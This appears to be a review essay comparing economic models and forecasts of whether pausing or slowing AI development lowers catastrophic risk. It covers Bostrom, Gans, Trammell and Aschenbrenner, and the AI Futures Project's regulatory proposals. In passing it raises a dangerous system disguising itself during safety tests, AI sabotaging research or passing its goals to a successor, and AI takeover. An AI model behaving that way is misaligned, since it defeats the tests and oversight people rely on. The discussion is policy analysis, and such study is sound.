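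Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, by 0.06 to 3.6 percent, but it does not always lengthen the pause or lower the risk. With AGI available today, tests extend the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the third stage of progress runs at 10 percent instead of 5, tests cut the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. This happens because the decision-maker launches earlier after good results, which saves people who would have died during a longer wait but makes the launch somewhat more dangerous. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them. He also assumes that a dangerous system cannot disguise itself. If it could, a pass would be weaker evidence of safety, and launching early after one would be riskier.

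### How a pause can backfire

All these calculations assume that somebody can set the launch date and that nothing else changes as a result. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm.

If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. If campaigners warn of disaster and none follows, even without a pause, later warnings will carry less weight. A campaign might also radicalize some of its supporters, or lead AI companies to unite against it and sideline their own safety researchers. It could intensify competition between countries by drawing attention to AI's strategic value.

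Badly designed or incomplete restrictions create other dangers. Rules could produce paperwork without reducing risk. Developers could continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and a national security exemption could push the work into military programs with less public oversight. Countries that had agreed to stop might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating.

Even a pause that everyone observed could have bad effects. It could cause a recession, and it would prolong exposure to existing AI systems and to background risk. Governments might build a control apparatus to enforce the pause and later use it for other purposes. A temporary pause could become a permanent ban. A compute or algorithmic overhang could also make progress after the pause more abrupt.

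The likelihood of these effects depends on who pauses. Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because this needs no enforcement and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Such a pause may be very short, since he estimates that the current leader is a few months ahead. A government moratorium or an international ban could last longer, but Bostrom sees more risk that it would continue after it was no longer needed.

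He assigns no probabilities to the items on this list and leaves them out of his equations. One reader replied that much of the list describes failed pauses, which don't count against a successful one. That is true of secret development and cheating, but not of recession or a permanent ban. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a pause still has to consider the failures, because a campaign may produce a bad pause. Bostrom also mentions that a failed campaign could help by leading governments to fund more safety research as an easier alternative.

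### Objections and replies

Much of the criticism concerns the paper's decision to count only the life expectancy and well-being of people now alive. In the discussion under the online version, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and that some want to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom agreed, but answered that concern for children favors a later launch while concern for aging parents favors an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He said the wish for humanity to survive belongs in a separate analysis, made from an impersonal standpoint. He had planned to include that analysis but set it aside, and he says he may never write it. This leaves a gap even in an argument limited to existing people, because the wish for humanity to outlive them is one of their preferences.

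Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, went further and compared the standard to the outlook of a person who will kill anyone in pursuit of a goal. He argued that it would have led earlier generations to risk humanity's future for slim chances of immortality. He also thought the assumptions settled the answer in advance. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the standard as the whole of ethics. He treats it as one view in a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share influence, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He added that governments in practice spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. Habryka accepted that governments give future people less weight, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction so long as everyone now alive is content.

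The mathematician Haggstrom focuses mainly on consent in *Full speed ahead!*. He argues that nobody should launch a superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He expects that most people would refuse to accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand years of life, but he offers no survey to support this. If he is right, the curve that Bostrom borrows from health economics greatly understates how cautious people are about such a gamble. Kulveit had similarly complained that the surgery analogy leaves the decision to a planner rather than the patient. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still benefit from an analysis of the odds.

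Haggstrom also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown the conclusions, since he can always present them as the result of a calculation from one moral standpoint. Bostrom does state in the paper that his analysis implies no particular policy. Kulveit predicted that people would still quote the paper as a general case for speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible.

A reader raised a separate objection to the high risks that the simplest model allows. Bostrom notes that his launch risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. The reader pointed out that the model would then justify killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, but the original gamble is arguably worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild.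 Bostrom replied that 97 percent is only the risk at which launching stops raising life expectancy, and that he does not call such a risk acceptable. He also saw a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing a technology to proceed, and noted that many people object to such unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

Some readers questioned the list of possible outcomes, arguing that a successful launch might benefit only a rich minority, or give a few people permanent power over everyone else, which could be worse than death for those they ruled. Others asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary medical research or cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperature in the hope of reviving them later) could give people long lives without superintelligence. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but he doubted that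 many people would choose cryonics and described progress against aging as slow so far.

In the most informative response, a reader reprogrammed Bostrom's basic model, found one misprint in his results, and then assumed that people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, the wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 to 1,008 years, while the risk of extinction at launch dropped from about 19 to about 6 percent. Every wait in Bostrom's basic results grew by at least four years. When the reader raised the sacrifice to half of life expectancy, every wait was at least 28 years.

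## Models in which delay buys information about harm

Bostrom's safety tests can change the best launch date because they reveal something about how dangerous a system is. Several economists have built models in which delay provides only this kind of information. In these models, the technology is either harmful or harmless from the start and nobody can make it safer, so waiting helps only if people learn which it is while they can still act on it.

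The idea comes from environmental economics. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that the case for postponing an irreversible development is stronger when knowledge about its consequences will arrive later. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann distinguished independent learning, which does not require the development, from dependent learning, which does. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of wild plants before anyone clears the land, but an oil company may have to drill to find out whether an offshore field is worth developing. If people can learn only by developing, the case for some development is stronger.

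### Learning with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume independent learning in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. Each sector in the model can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Their examples are disinformation that damages democracy, mass unemployment and cyberattacks that disrupt production, so the catastrophe in this model is not extinction. When a disaster strikes, each sector using the new technology has some chance of being unable to switch back, and its losses then continue forever.

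Let μ be the probability, on current knowledge, that a disaster will ever come. If one is coming, it arrives at a rate of λ per year, however many sectors have adopted the technology. Each quiet year is therefore mild evidence of safety, and μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In their numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years to arrive on average. Without a disaster, μ falls to 13 percent after ten years, 8 percent after 20 and 3 percent after 40. The hazard rate, μλ, starts at 1 percent a year and falls with μ, even though the technology itself is no safer. Jones's planner, by contrast, knows the risk from the start.

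A sector should switch once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. With both technologies equally suited to every sector, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (d − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are the yearly outputs of the new and old technologies, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. η is the chance of getting stuck, ρ is the discount rate, and d is the yearly damage after a disaster as a multiple of the new technology's output. The bracket is the output that a stuck sector gives up by not returning to the old technology, plus the amount by which the damage it suffers exceeds what it produces.

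Sectors with low potential damage should therefore switch first, and the others should follow as μ falls and the new technology's lead over the old one grows. Acemoglu and Lensman set d between 1 and 5, η at one half, the discount rate at 4 percent and the old technology's growth at 2 percent. They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. The dates in the table come from solving their condition for each sector.

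| Stage of adoption, if no disaster occurs | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half of sectors have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All sectors have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

In this model, delay reduces the number of sectors that a disaster can trap, but it does not change the 20 percent chance of a disaster. In the slower-growth case, roughly 60 percent of disasters would become known before any sector had switched.

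In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth in the new technology makes it optimal to start adoption earlier, because the technology soon outperforms the old one, but to extend it more slowly to the most dangerous sectors. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities. At 2.6 percent growth, the present value of all future net damage in a stuck sector with d = 3 is 143 times the new technology's current yearly output. At 3.8 percent, it is 1,000 times. Faster growth also means that a year's delay gives up a smaller share of the technology's total discounted value. As the growth rate g_N approaches the discount rate, optimal adoption falls to zero.

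This result depends heavily on how damage grows. In the paper's *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman hold the damage from a disaster constant, and faster growth then makes faster adoption optimal. The same is true in the main model for sectors where the damage is smaller than the technology's output. They defend proportional damage by arguing that a more capable AI does more harm when people misuse it. That is plausible, but the damage in their stuck sectors also grows forever with no remedy, and a growth rate of 3.8 percent is very close to the 4 percent discount rate.

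The model has a larger difficulty with extinction. Society learns from the disaster itself and then protects the sectors that have not switched, but extinction would leave nobody to learn. Any useful information would have to come from research or smaller accidents. Acemoglu and Lensman also acknowledge Jones's point that subtracting damage from output may not be a suitable way to value existential risk.

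### Learning from use

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (2025), Joshua Gans, a different economist from Gan, questions the assumption that knowledge arrives with time. He argues that if regulators learn about harms such as misinformation and job losses from real-world use, they should generally want faster adoption. Laboratory tests can measure a product's direct effects but may miss what happens once millions of people change their behavior. For example, generative AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, while also giving them new ways to learn.

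An example with invented numbers, loosely based on Gans's two-period model, shows how much the source of information matters. Suppose a technology provides a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if the whole economy uses it. There is a 20 percent chance that it also does harm of 4 in both periods. Nobody can stop using it after starting, and both periods count equally. Starting at once has an expected value of 2 × (1 − 0.2 × 4) = 0.4.

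Now suppose society waits one period. If time alone reveals whether the technology is harmful, people adopt it in the second period only if it is safe, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If only use reveals the harm, people learn nothing by waiting. Adoption still looks worthwhile, with an expected value of 0.2, so they go ahead. They lose a period of benefits, and the chance of adopting a harmful technology remains 20 percent.

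| First-period policy | How people learn about harm | Expected value | Chance that the whole economy adopts a harmful technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everywhere | From time or use | 0.40 | 20% |
| Wait | From time alone | 0.80 | 0% |
| Wait | Only from use | 0.20 | 20% |
| Try it in a tenth of the economy | Only from use, and the trial always reveals harm | 0.76 | 0% |
| Try it in a tenth of the economy | Only from use, and the trial has a 10% chance of revealing harm | 0.27 | 18% |

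The case for waiting also depends on irreversibility. If people could abandon the technology as soon as they knew it was harmful, starting everywhere at once would be worth 1.0 whether they learned from time or from use, so waiting would be a mistake in either case.

Learning from use can even justify adopting a technology that looks like a bad bet. If the harm in the example is 6 instead of 4, the expected value of using the technology for one period is −0.2. With reversible adoption, society should still try it, because it expects to lose 0.2 in the first period and gain 0.8 in the second. In general, for a benefit b, a larger harm d and a discount factor β (the weight on the second period), full adoption is worthwhile if

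μ ≤ (1 + β)b/(d + βb).

A 2024 draft of Gans's paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation there gives a plus.

Gans finds more mixed results when adoption is irreversible. An optimistic planner should adopt the technology more cautiously than if no learning were possible, whether information comes from the passage of time or from use. A mildly pessimistic planner may adopt some of it to learn about harm if only use provides information, but has no such reason to adopt if information comes with time.

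The argument for acceleration is weaker when the danger is a permanent loss of control over AI, because using the system might reveal the danger only by causing the catastrophe, and nobody could then reverse the decision. Wide use could still provide warnings through smaller failures, but their absence would be reassuring only if smaller failures would probably come before a large one.

### How much use is enough

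The last two rows of the table differ only in how much a small trial reveals. If a trial in a tenth of the economy always exposes the harm, it is almost as good as free information. If the chance of exposing the harm equals the share of the economy that adopts, as Gans assumes, the best trial in the example covers two-thirds of the economy and is worth 0.47, little better than starting everywhere. Fisher and Hanemann likewise argued that when people can learn only by developing land, the right policy depends on how much they must develop to learn.

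Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release an AI system to a limited group and withdraw it if the results are bad. They assume that the first few users provide the most information, and find that such a test is worthwhile when the danger is very uncertain and the release is reversible. Developers in their model bear only part of the harm and are more optimistic than society, so they test on too many people and sometimes release systems that a regulator would withdraw. Under the best policy, the regulator chooses between immediate release and a limited test, then uses the test results to decide on wider release. Guerreiro and colleagues interpret Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a test of this kind.

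Gans reaches a similar practical conclusion in an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), where he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in AI development. However, delaying deployment can still allow experiments, because developers can test the finished system in confinement, as in Bostrom's model. They can't run these tests during a pause that begins before the system exists. The claim that alignment research needs frontier models similarly assumes that the research depends on having such systems to study.

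### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a single firm that decides how far to develop or deploy a technology and can never reverse a step. Information about harm can come from both the passage of time and the scale of the technology. The two sources may interact, because some side effects become visible only after a technology has operated at a certain scale for long enough. The regulator does not know how much the firm has learned or exactly how it weighs profits against harm.

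They study an adaptive speed limit, a rule that caps the technology's scale at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology directly, given what it knows at the time. It may raise the next cap after reassuring evidence and may leave it unchanged after bad news. Below the cap, the firm may move as slowly as it likes and pays no tax.

Their main theorem shows that, even in the worst case, society does at least as well on average under the speed limit as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly. This holds however the firm learns and for a broad class of firm preferences. No tax or other rule in their model can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then no rule can outperform direct control. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Society would then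 want it to hold back too, because a firm in this model is more willing than society to gamble on the technology.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The technology is irreversible and is either good or bad. Greater scale always helps society if it is good and always hurts if it is bad.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and they start with the same beliefs about the danger.
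- The firm's payoff is a convex function of society's, meaning that it gives relatively more weight to large gains or less to large losses.

The theorem requires shared beliefs, so it does not cover Guerreiro and colleagues' model, in which developers stay more optimistic than society. It also does not cover rival firms.

A second theorem covers the case where the technology has a finite number of possible levels. In that case, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with the best guarantee that is also credible, meaning that the regulator would never have reason to switch to a different policy.

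Neither theorem shows that the cap should be low. If the evidence favors full speed, the right cap does not slow the firm, and if it favors a pause, the cap stays at the technology's current level. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the cap should be and who should set it. They also show that their results still hold if time lets people reduce the danger as well as learn about it, provided the regulator accounts for this when setting the cap. Gan instead studies a regulator who does not know how productive safety research will be.

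Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, because stronger systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. The absence of harm is weak evidence by itself. At the learning rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example, three years without harm lower the probability of an eventual disaster only from 20 to about 18 percent. Koh and Sanguanmoo's argument about learning from scaling is stronger, since a pause would have delayed that learning.

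## Trammell and Aschenbrenner on why slower progress can add risk

In the learning models, a technology does no harm until someone adopts it, so waiting is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, instead assume that dangerous technology already exists, so risk continues even if progress stops. They conclude that the rate of technological progress that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may well be high.

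The argument goes back to Aschenbrenner (2019), a preliminary draft with the same title. The economist Philip Trammell later joined as coauthor, and Gan cites a version from January 2026. Unless noted, the equations and results below come from the December 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024). In that version, catastrophe means human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare, caused by any human technology, including AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens.

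### Time spent at each level of technology

Let A be the world's level of technology and δ(A) the yearly hazard rate at that level. A higher level may be more dangerous, for example because more people can engineer a pathogen, or safer, because doctors can detect and treat new diseases. The cumulative hazard is then

H = ∫ δ(A) dt.

Technology passes through each level once on its way up, so the same total can be added up level by level. If v(A) is the speed at which technology passes level A, a small advance dA takes dA/v(A) years, and

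H = ∫ [δ(A)/v(A)] dA.

In this model, the total hazard from a range of technology levels is inversely proportional to the speed of progress through it, so halving the speed doubles the hazard. This is true even if the next levels are more dangerous than the present one. Faster progress then raises the hazard rate at first, because the dangerous levels arrive sooner, but the world spends less time at them. People living through the change could easily conclude, wrongly, that faster progress had lowered their chances of survival.

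A permanent halt is the worst case because it keeps the hazard rate at its current level forever. H then grows without limit, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also imagine a disaster that returns the world to 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

### Danger from each advance

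The calculation changes for step hazard, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. They let the hazard rate depend on speed raised to a power ζ (zeta). Leaving safety policy aside for the moment,

hazard rate = k(A) × v^ζ, so H = ∫ k(A) × v(A)^(ζ−1) dA.

When ζ = 0, the hazard rate does not depend on speed, which makes it the state hazard described in the previous section. When ζ = 1, speed cancels out of the total risk, as it does for step hazard in Gan's equation. When ζ is above 1, faster progress makes each advance more dangerous, so slower progress is safer.

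For each of the three cases, the table gives the probability of catastrophe over a hypothetical stretch of technological progress that takes ten years at normal speed, with a hazard rate of 1 percent a year.

| How the hazard rate depends on speed | Half speed (20 years) | Normal speed (10 years) | Double speed (5 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0) | 18% | 10% | 5% |
| In proportion to speed (ζ = 1) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
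| In proportion to speed squared (ζ = 2) | 5% | 10% | 18% |

In the last row, half speed cuts the hazard rate to 0.25 percent a year. The cumulative hazard over 20 years is then 0.05, compared with 0.10 at normal speed.

A pause does not produce this benefit. If developers stop for ten years and then proceed at normal speed, they also finish after 20 years, but they make each advance as hastily as before, so the cumulative hazard is still 0.10. When haste is the danger, a delay helps only if developers use the extra time to move more slowly, and it adds risk if they rush afterward to catch up. Only a permanent halt removes step hazard, because the later advances never happen.

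State and step hazard probably exist together. In that case there may be a safest speed, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in the newest version of their paper, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter article. That speed is above zero as long as there is any state hazard. Suppose that at normal speed in the ten-year stretch, state hazard accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the 1 percent annual hazard, and step hazard, which rises with the square of speed, accounts for the other 0.8. Half speed is then safest, with a cumulative hazard of 0.08. The total is 0.10 at quarter speed, the same as at normal speed, and about 0.21 at a tenth of normal speed. If the two shares are reversed, the safest speed is double the normal one.

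More generally, a slight slowdown lowers risk if the yearly step hazard times ζ − 1 exceeds the yearly state hazard. This condition is not especially narrow, although 2PM concludes from the paper that slower progress is safer only under very narrow conditions. Whether the condition holds for AI depends on ζ and on how much of today's danger comes from new advances, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate neither.

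### Wealth as a source of safety

Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate eventually falls toward zero, and fast enough for H to stay finite. The accounting so far gives no reason to expect this, but Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft offered one: richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Danger would first rise with economic growth and then fall, as pollution has done in some countries, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Matt Clancy, in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), explains that faster growth could help even though a larger economy is more dangerous in any given year, because people would go through fewer dangerous years before they were rich enough to prioritize safety.

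In the 2024 version, a planner keeps a share x of the consumption that technology makes possible and gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning risky products or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption is A × x, and

hazard rate = δ₀ × A^α × x^β.

Here δ₀ is a constant, α measures how quickly danger grows with technology, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Technology grows at a steady rate g. At first the planner sacrifices nothing, and the hazard rate rises. Growing wealth raises the value of life relative to consumption, as it does for Jones's planner, and at some point the planner starts giving up consumption for safety. The hazard rate then begins to fall. In the long run it declines at a rate of

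g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where γ, as in Jones's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses value.

Survival depends on several conditions:

- γ must be greater than 1. If it equals 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow to keep H finite. If it is below 1, the hazard rate levels off above zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite macroeconomic studies that put γ above 1.
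- β must be greater than α, so that a society could make itself safer by freezing its consumption and devoting all further gains in technology to safety. Otherwise only a collapse in consumption could bring the hazard rate to zero.
- Technology must keep growing fast enough. Steady exponential growth is sufficient.
- The planner must balance consumption against safety correctly. The planner can be impatient, since the result holds for any ordinary discount rate.

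They also assume that β exceeds 1, which means that safety spending has diminishing returns.

To illustrate, Trammell and Aschenbrenner set growth at 2 percent, the discount rate at 2 percent, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2. They choose δ₀ so that today's hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year, a figure from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. With these values, the hazard rate peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving indefinitely.

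A sudden ten-year leap forward raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points, because the world skips ten years of hazard. A ten-year standstill lowers it by about the same amount, and a one-year standstill lowers it by less than 0.1 points. Halving the growth rate forever would at least double the remaining cumulative hazard and reduce the chance of survival to 42 percent or less. The argument is therefore much stronger against permanently slow growth than against a short pause.

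In a discussion of the 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Issa Rice asked why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most people who discuss AI risk are thinking about the next 20 to 100. The question also applies to the 2024 simulation. From today onward the cumulative hazard is about 0.43, of which only 0.03 falls in the 25 years before the peak. Most of it accumulates over the following centuries, as the hazard rate slowly declines. In the AI Futures Project's example, by contrast, a 75 percent risk falls within an 18-month takeoff period.

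### Safety spending that responds to speed

A planner who can adjust safety spending may also change the result for step hazard. Faster progress raises the hazard rate, which gives the planner a reason to sacrifice more. Once such sacrifices have begun, a brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as

ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1).

With β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the limit is 5. If ζ is 2 and policy is fixed, doubling the speed over a short stretch would double the hazard from that stretch. If the planner responds instead, the hazard falls by about a third.

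However, the limit on ζ is still 1 until the sacrifices begin. In the simulation, the planner makes none for another 25 years, so with those numbers a slowdown today would still reduce step hazard if ζ were above 1.

The higher limit also depends on one safety measure covering many dangerous projects at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which protects against all biological experiments under way. Protective equipment is different because every laboratory needs its own. AI safety probably includes both kinds of work. Several developers can use the same method for training a safer model, but each new model needs its own tests.

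### Whether societies buy enough safety

Aschenbrenner first presented the draft in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019). Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, replied that countries spend money on dangerous things because they are rivals, not because their people consume too little. If he is right, a richer world might put its extra wealth into weapons or an AI race, which the model's planner would never do because it has no rivals.

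Present spending partly supports this doubt. Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years would lower the risk of catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 to 1.75 percent or less. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that this implies a β of at least 87, far above the 2 in their simulation. With a β of 87 and the other numbers unchanged, their planner would already be giving up 3 or 4 percent of consumption and would have cut the hazard rate by about 95 percent. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million a year specifically on existential risk in 2020, or roughly a millionth of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that his figure leaves out the cost of regulations and of work on smaller disasters, but the gap between actual spending and the planner's is still very large. They accept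 that bad policy could weaken or reverse their result.

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether humanity is passing through a temporary period of danger. According to a forum *Summary* of the paper, he considers Aschenbrenner's model the best argument for that idea but objects that it ties danger to consumption, while the most worrying risks come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model meets this objection because its hazard rate rises directly with technology. The later model still requires that spending be able to offset whatever dangers technology creates, which is the condition that β exceeds α. They show what follows from this condition but cannot show that future technologies will satisfy it.

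### When safety improves with time

Trammell and Aschenbrenner provide a counterexample to their own argument, in which safety improves with the calendar, however fast technology advances:

hazard rate = A/(1 + t)².

If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the cumulative hazard is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, it outpaces the safety measures, so the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible.

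A short pause can reduce overall risk even if people learn only a little during it. In the 2024 simulation, a one-year standstill adds 0.001 to a remaining cumulative hazard of about 0.43. A year of safety work offsets this if it permanently lowers all later hazard by 0.23 percent. If the planner relaxes other precautions in response, the work has to make technology about 0.9 percent safer. Houlden assumes far higher rates, of 10 and 20 percent a year. But if safety research achieves nothing, slowing down adds risk, as Gan also finds.

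These break-even figures are so low because the simulation puts very little of the danger in the present. If today's hazard rate were 1 percent a year and the later hazard were unchanged, a one-year pause would need about ten times as much safety progress to break even.

### When advanced technology never becomes safe

If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary slowdown, but the slowdown can affect when it happens. With γ at 0.5 and the other preferences and growth rates from the simulation, the hazard rate eventually settles at 0.5 percent a year, and humanity survives about 200 more years on average from that point. If progress stopped with the rate at today's 0.1 percent, humanity would survive 1,000 years on average. Anyone who values those extra centuries has a reason to slow down.

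A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible when catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If the hazard rate is proportional to 1/A, where A is the level of technology, and A grows in proportion to time, the cumulative hazard H is infinite. If A instead grows with the square of time, H is finite. The hazard rate at each level of technology is the same in both cases, but in the second the world moves to safer levels quickly enough that it may survive.

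### When only AI slows down

The result about time spent at each level applies when all technologies that affect the hazard rate speed up or slow down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that governments can often be more selective. For example, supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than changing the pace of all research.

Slowing only AI is selective in the same way. Work on computer security, pandemic defenses and AI safety could continue, and people could use the results when more capable AI arrived. For AI developers, these improvements come with time, as in the counterexample. But the slowdown would also prolong the background risk that drives Binder's model.

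A delay would also make people poorer for a while. If AI raises growth from 2 to 10 percent a year, as in one of Jones's examples, a one-year delay would leave the world about 8 percent poorer at each later date. With the simulation's values for β and γ, a planner already spending on safety would respond by accepting a hazard rate about 2 percent higher. A planner who had not yet started spending on safety would change nothing.

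The wealth from advanced AI may come too late to make that AI safe. Growiec and Prettner warn that efforts to reduce the danger may fail if an AI's goals become fixed before people recognize the risk. If growth comes from other sources, people can spend the proceeds on safety before they build the dangerous system.

Some readers have nevertheless taken the paper as support for faster AI development. The commentator James Pethokoukis, in *AI acceleration*, likens it to his own argument that technological progress makes societies rich and capable enough to deal with unexpected problems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, say their results are no argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by leading the planner to adopt strict regulation sooner. They favor measures that target particular dangers and do little to slow technological progress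 in general. Slowing AI fits that description less well as AI takes over more of the research in other fields, because it slows those fields too.

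## What forecasters and researchers judge a year or two would buy

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, a one-year standstill breaks even if safety work during that year permanently lowers all later hazard by 0.23 percent. Their equations cannot show how much a real year of safety work would lower it. Some forecasters and AI researchers have used their judgment to estimate the effect of a year or two of delay, and their estimates range from almost nothing to halving the risk.

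### The AI Futures Project's example

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project worked through an example of what US regulation might achieve. In it, a takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover. If the government capped the risk companies could take and had independent assessors estimate it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent and the United States would still stay ahead of China.

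This is a 63 percent fall in cumulative hazard, from 1.386 to 0.51. The forecasters divide the remaining risk among three companies and get an average of roughly 1 percent a month for each, which fits a takeoff of about 17 months (3 × 17 × 0.01 = 0.51). If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a total risk of 40 percent would average about 0.6 percent a month for each company.

The forecasters concede that a limit of 1 percent a month is enormously high. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times that rate. They also doubt that companies could easily meet even this limit, because AI would change so fast during the takeoff.

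The 40 and 75 percent figures are only examples, and the forecasters do not know how fast takeoff will be or how hard alignment is (alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend). To support the claim that a well-used year would substantially reduce risk, they cite their own risk estimates for two scenarios in an earlier publication, *AI 2040*, and those estimates are also judgments.

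The forecasters give more support for their estimate of how much time is available. They estimate that US companies are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. However, Chinese developers make much of their progress by training on the outputs of American models and adopting methods that Americans discovered. If US companies halted, Chinese developers would lose that help, and the forecasters think China would need about a year to catch up. They conclude that the United States can gain at most a year or so by acting alone.

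### Four policies and the delay they produce

The simplest of the project's four options is a pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. The forecasters regard the pause as a stopgap until other rules are ready.

The next option would require each company to devote at least 70 percent of its computing power to outside customers and at least 25 percent to safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research. Companies would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. Auditors would then not need to decide which projects count as safety research, which is hard because most projects advance both safety and capability. A company that included capability research in the published share would use its own computing power to produce results its competitors could also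 use. The forecasters would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent. Even with publication, they assume that the full 25 percent would advance capability as much as spending another 5 percent of computing power directly on capability research.

Alternatively, the government could restrict which models companies use for AI research, for example to those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This slows development most when the takeoff is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the newest one. It also delays when an AI could sabotage research or give its successor its own goals. The forecasters would combine a pause with either this rule or the computing minimums, but not both.

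The forecasters' ideal in August was a cap on risk, and the 40 percent figure depends on it. A cap such as 1 percent a month would let a company advance quickly if it had strong evidence of safety, and would reward it for choosing safer but less efficient methods. The forecasters warned that companies would press the assessors for favorable estimates and that a government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

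By November, the project's own blog had published Westover (2026), *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which argues against a rule similar to this policy. The rule would require a company to convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors under pressure would probably approve dangerous models. The rule might also take effect too late. If Westover is right, a government that adopted the policy today should not expect the fall from 75 to 40 percent.

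The project's members have also used a forecasting model to estimate how much delay specific restrictions would cause. The table's first row comes from Larsen and Dean, and the others come from Lifland, who reports medians with wide uncertainty.

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| At most 15% of computing power for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year before AI rapidly improves itself |
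| New models wait 60 to 90 days before helping with AI research | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| The same rule with a 14-day wait | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| A six-week delay to one large training run while other research continues | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |

The last row shows that halting one activity may delay overall development only slightly, because researchers can keep improving their methods during the six weeks and use the improvements in the postponed run.

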